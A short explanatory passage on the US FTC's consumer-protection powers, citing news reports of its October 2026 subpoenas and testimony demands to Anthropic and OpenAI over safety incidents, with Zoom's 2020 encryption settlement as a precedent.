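The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has powers that reach further. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

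This inquiry began after the incidents it concerns, so it can affect only later releases, and it hasn't established that either company broke the law. But the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices at most companies, whether or not they develop models, so a platform vendor that made false claims about its agents' safeguards could face the same kind of inquiry. In November 2020, for example, the business software maker Zoom settled FTC charges that it had misled users about its encryption, and agreed to independent reviews of its security programme every two years.
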